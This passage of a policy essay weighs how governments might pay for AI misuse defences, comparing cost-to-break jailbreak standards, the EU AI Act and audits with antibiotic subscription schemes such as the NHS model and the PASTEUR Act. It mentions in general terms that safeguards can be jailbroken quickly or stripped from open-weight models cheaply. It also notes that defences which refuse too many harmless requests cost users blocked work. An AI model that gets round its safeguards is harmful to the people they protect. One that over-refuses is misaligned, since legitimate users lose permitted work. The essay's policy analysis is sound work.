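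This kind of standard costs more to check. Testers who spend $100,000 without success may just have been unlucky. If each dollar has the same chance of success, they must spend about $300,000 without success before they can be 95 per cent confident that the average cost of a successful attack exceeds $100,000. The result also depends on the testers' skill, so a developer that could choose them might pick weak ones. The regulator would still have to raise the threshold as models became more dangerous. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as capabilities grow.

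The EU's AI Act sets general duties instead of a numerical requirement. Developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. Avoiding that fine would justify spending €60 million a year on safeguards if they lowered the yearly chance of paying it by ten percentage points.

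A "state of the art" standard stays current longer than a checklist because its meaning changes as testers improve. But it doesn't specify how much protection is enough, and a developer that thinks officials will struggle to prove a breach has less reason to spend. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know whether they have changed what companies spend on defence.

Illinois has passed an audit law, and audits let someone outside the company check its claims. An auditor who reads documents can confirm that a company ran its tests and fixed the problems they revealed, but a company can follow all its procedures and still have a model that takes ten minutes to jailbreak. An auditor who attacks the model would discover that. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them a bonus for each serious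 weakness they find.

### Paying for antibiotics that doctors rarely use

Standards and liability give developers a reason to use existing defences, but they may not fund the development of new ones. Governments have faced a similar problem with new antibiotics, which earn little because doctors keep them in reserve. They have tried to solve it with subscriptions, which pay the company a fixed sum each year, however much of the drug doctors prescribe.

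The UK's health service awarded its first such contracts in July 2022 for two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime with avibactam, according to NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) puts the payments at up to £10 million a year for each drug.

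For the permanent scheme, a panel scores each drug, and the score determines the payment. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* gives these amounts for England:

| Share of the maximum score | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20m |
| 70–79% | £15m |
| 60–69% | £10m |
| 50–59% | £5m |

Contracts last three years at first, and the health service can extend them to a total of 15. It can also move a drug to a higher or lower band, or end the contract if the drug is no longer worth the money. The company must guarantee supply and may not tie its sales staff's pay to sales of the drug.

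The results so far provide little evidence on whether subscriptions lead to new drugs. Both drugs in the pilot existed before it began, so it could not show that the payments prompted their invention. In the survey *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England*, 58 per cent of 235 hospital specialists expected the scheme to encourage research, but this is opinion, and fewer than a third of those invited replied. Respondents also reported using more cefiderocol after the scheme began. A fixed fee removes the company's reason to promote the drug, but it may also remove a hospital's financial reason to use less of it.

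The permanent scheme is late. When NHS England (2024) invited bids, it planned to start the contracts in April 2026, but according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026), awards are likely in November, with contracts starting in the first quarter of 2027. Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* reports that the Access to Medicine Foundation found a 35 per cent decline in the number of antimicrobials that large research companies are developing. The decline doesn't prove that subscriptions fail, because fifteen years in England's top band would pay a company £300 million, far less than the $3.1 billion that McDonnell and colleagues cite as the reward needed to make a new antibiotic worthwhile.

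The proposed PASTEUR Act in the United States would come much closer. *The PASTEUR Act* (2026), a summary of the Senate bill from Senator Michael Bennet's office, describes a $6 billion fund that would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each drug, for up to ten years or until a generic version appears. The largest contract would be worth $3 billion, so the fund could cover only two of those, or eight ten-year contracts at the lowest rate. The money would go further in practice because the government would subtract the drug's net revenue from each annual payment. Companies would also have to report data on resistance.

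Congress has not passed the PASTEUR Act. CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that the bill first appeared in 2020 and had never reached a floor vote when House members introduced a new version in February 2026. Some lawmakers had doubted that the money would buy very good drugs, or worried that officials would have too much freedom in choosing who received it. The new version therefore includes a scoring system, as the UK scheme does.

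The EU adopted two antibiotic incentives in November 2026, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*. One is a voluntary subscription for member states, and the other is a voucher that lets the maker of a priority antibiotic keep competitors away from another of its medicines for longer. A subscription can reward a company for keeping an antibiotic available and effective, whereas a voucher rewards it for developing the drug, and the company can profit even if resistance soon spreads.

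### What a payment for AI defences would have to measure

Under an AI subscription, the government would pay the inventor of a defence a yearly fee, and every developer could use the defence without a licence fee. This would best suit a costly new type of defence that protects third parties or that rivals could copy. Antibiotic subscriptions separate payment from use so that doctors can use new drugs sparingly. With AI defences, the purpose would be to get the developer of the weakest model to adopt a good defence as soon as possible, which a licence fee might discourage.

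Before paying, the government would need to know that the defence worked and kept working. The criteria that Anderson and colleagues found in antibiotic schemes have fairly close equivalents for AI defences.

| What antibiotic schemes look for | Equivalent for an AI defence |
|---|---|
| Works against the most dangerous bacteria | Blocks help with the most harmful misuse |
| Works better than existing drugs | Costs more to break than defences already in use |
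| No cross-resistance | Attacks that beat other defences don't beat it |
| Few harmful side effects | Blocks little legitimate work |
| Secure supply | The inventor repairs it quickly |

For AI defences, the equivalent of monitoring antibiotic resistance would be regular testing by attackers who know how the defence works and can adapt to it. Since May 2023, according to *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)*, UK hospitals have been enrolling patients who receive newly licensed antibiotics so that researchers can see how well the drugs work in ordinary use.

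Suppose the government sets a maximum fee of *A* dollars a year and counts the defence as broken whenever testers beat it for less than $100,000. If they need *F* days on average to find a new attack after each repair, and the inventor takes *D* days to fix it, the yearly payment could be

*A* × *F*/(*F* + *D*)

With an *A* of $10 million, the inventor would receive $7.4 million if the defence took 20 days to break (*F*) and 7 days to repair (*D*). Cutting the repair time to two days would raise the payment to $9.1 million, and making the defence take 60 days to break would raise it to $9.0 million, so the inventor would choose whichever improvement was cheaper. A filter that testers broke in a day and the inventor repaired in a week would earn only $1.25 million.

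The government could still overpay under this formula. If criminals found a weakness before the testers did, the defence would be open to attack for longer than *D*. If testers worked less hard, *F* would rise even though the defence had not improved, so the government would have to set their hours and reward them for breaking the defence. It would also need to check how much harm the defence prevents, because paying millions to protect one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another.

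A single successful attack on a defence should not end the payments for it. *The importance of monitoring a new antibiotic* notes that the EU's disease control agency warned of resistance to ceftazidime with avibactam in June 2018, 15 months after the drug's UK launch. The UK still awarded the drug one of the first subscription contracts four years later. A drug that fails against some bacteria can still save patients infected with others, and a defence that experts can beat may still stop other attackers.

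### Public money for shared research and testing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that governments should help develop defensive technologies directly. In the foreword to a collection of proposed projects, IFP says that AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse, but that in the worst case this incentive could be tiny compared with the danger to the public. It adds that nothing guarantees defensive abilities will improve as fast as offensive ones. IFP estimates that research on AI misuse and misalignment accounts for about 2 per cent of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. Its precedent for government action is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months.

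The argument is strongest for work that no company can profit from. For example, the earlier $6 million defence would save four developers more than it cost, but none of them would pay for it alone. The same reasoning applies to independent testing, a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, and structural defences that anyone may copy. IFP also wants more work on defences that assume dangerous abilities will spread widely, such as tools that find and repair software flaws. These defences would help even against attackers who use open-weight models.

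Public money can replace private spending instead of adding to it. Suppose a developer would have spent $8 million on its own classifier, and the government gives it $10 million for the same work. If the developer then moves its $8 million to another project, the grant adds only $2 million to defence. The same grant for a test that no developer would have paid for adds the full $10 million. Officials can't easily tell the two cases apart, because a developer that wants a grant has an incentive to say it would do nothing without one. They could reduce the problem by requiring recipients to publish their results, since developers, who will usually pay for their own protection, have little reason to pay for work that protects their rivals.

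### Blocked work, small developers and wasted money

Any policy that penalises only successful attacks encourages developers to refuse too much. In the contest example where users lose three times as much in blocked work as the developer spends on defence, the developer already spends the right amount, 8, for an intact defence. If it had to pay for all the harm to outsiders but not for the blocked work, it would spend 18. A standard or payment should therefore also limit how many harmless requests a defence refuses. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers refuse few harmless requests, so a strict limit is achievable for some kinds of misuse. Cybersecurity would need a looser limit because its harmful and harmless requests look so similar.

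Standards also burden small developers more. Spending $300,000 to certify a model is trivial for OpenAI but could use up a tenth of a start-up's $3 million budget. It would make more sense to exempt models with few dangerous abilities, or to pay for the tests with public money, than to exempt small companies, whose models may be as dangerous as anyone else's. Anderson and colleagues warn that small companies can also struggle to meet long lists of criteria in antibiotic schemes, and suggest a short list of essential requirements with optional additions.

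Developers of open-weight models could not meet a cost-to-break standard if users could strip out the safeguards for $200. A strictly applied $100,000 threshold would ban the open release of any model with dangerous abilities. Some people would welcome that, but it would take away tools like the one Hugging Face used to defend itself. A regulator could instead apply the threshold only to help that existing open models can't give. That would avoid penalising developers for harm they can't prevent, but the exemption would grow each time somebody released a better open model.

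Because attackers adapt, governments may pay for defences that soon fail. IFP's advice on timing partly addresses this risk. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable, so IFP recommends that governments prepare to act quickly but hold off on the spending until that happens. Waiting makes less sense for protection against attacks that are already happening.

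Paying in instalments also limits the government's loss, but it moves the risk to the inventor. Suppose a defence costs $6 million to build, and attackers break it beyond repair after three months. A government that had paid $12 million in advance for a year's protection would have wasted most of it. If it had instead agreed to pay $1 million for each month the defence worked, it would have spent $3 million, and the inventor would have lost $3 million. An inventor that feared this would demand a higher fee or not build the defence, and a small company might be unable to borrow the money to build it.

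The antibiotic schemes divide this risk differently. The UK can cut its payments for a drug as the drug's value falls. Under the House version of the PASTEUR Act, a contract would stay in force even if the government later removed the bacteria the drug treats from its list of threats, according to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026). Companies can plan around this promise, but taxpayers may pay for something they no longer need. For AI defences, which can fail within days, a government could pay part of the development cost in advance and the rest only while the defence kept working.
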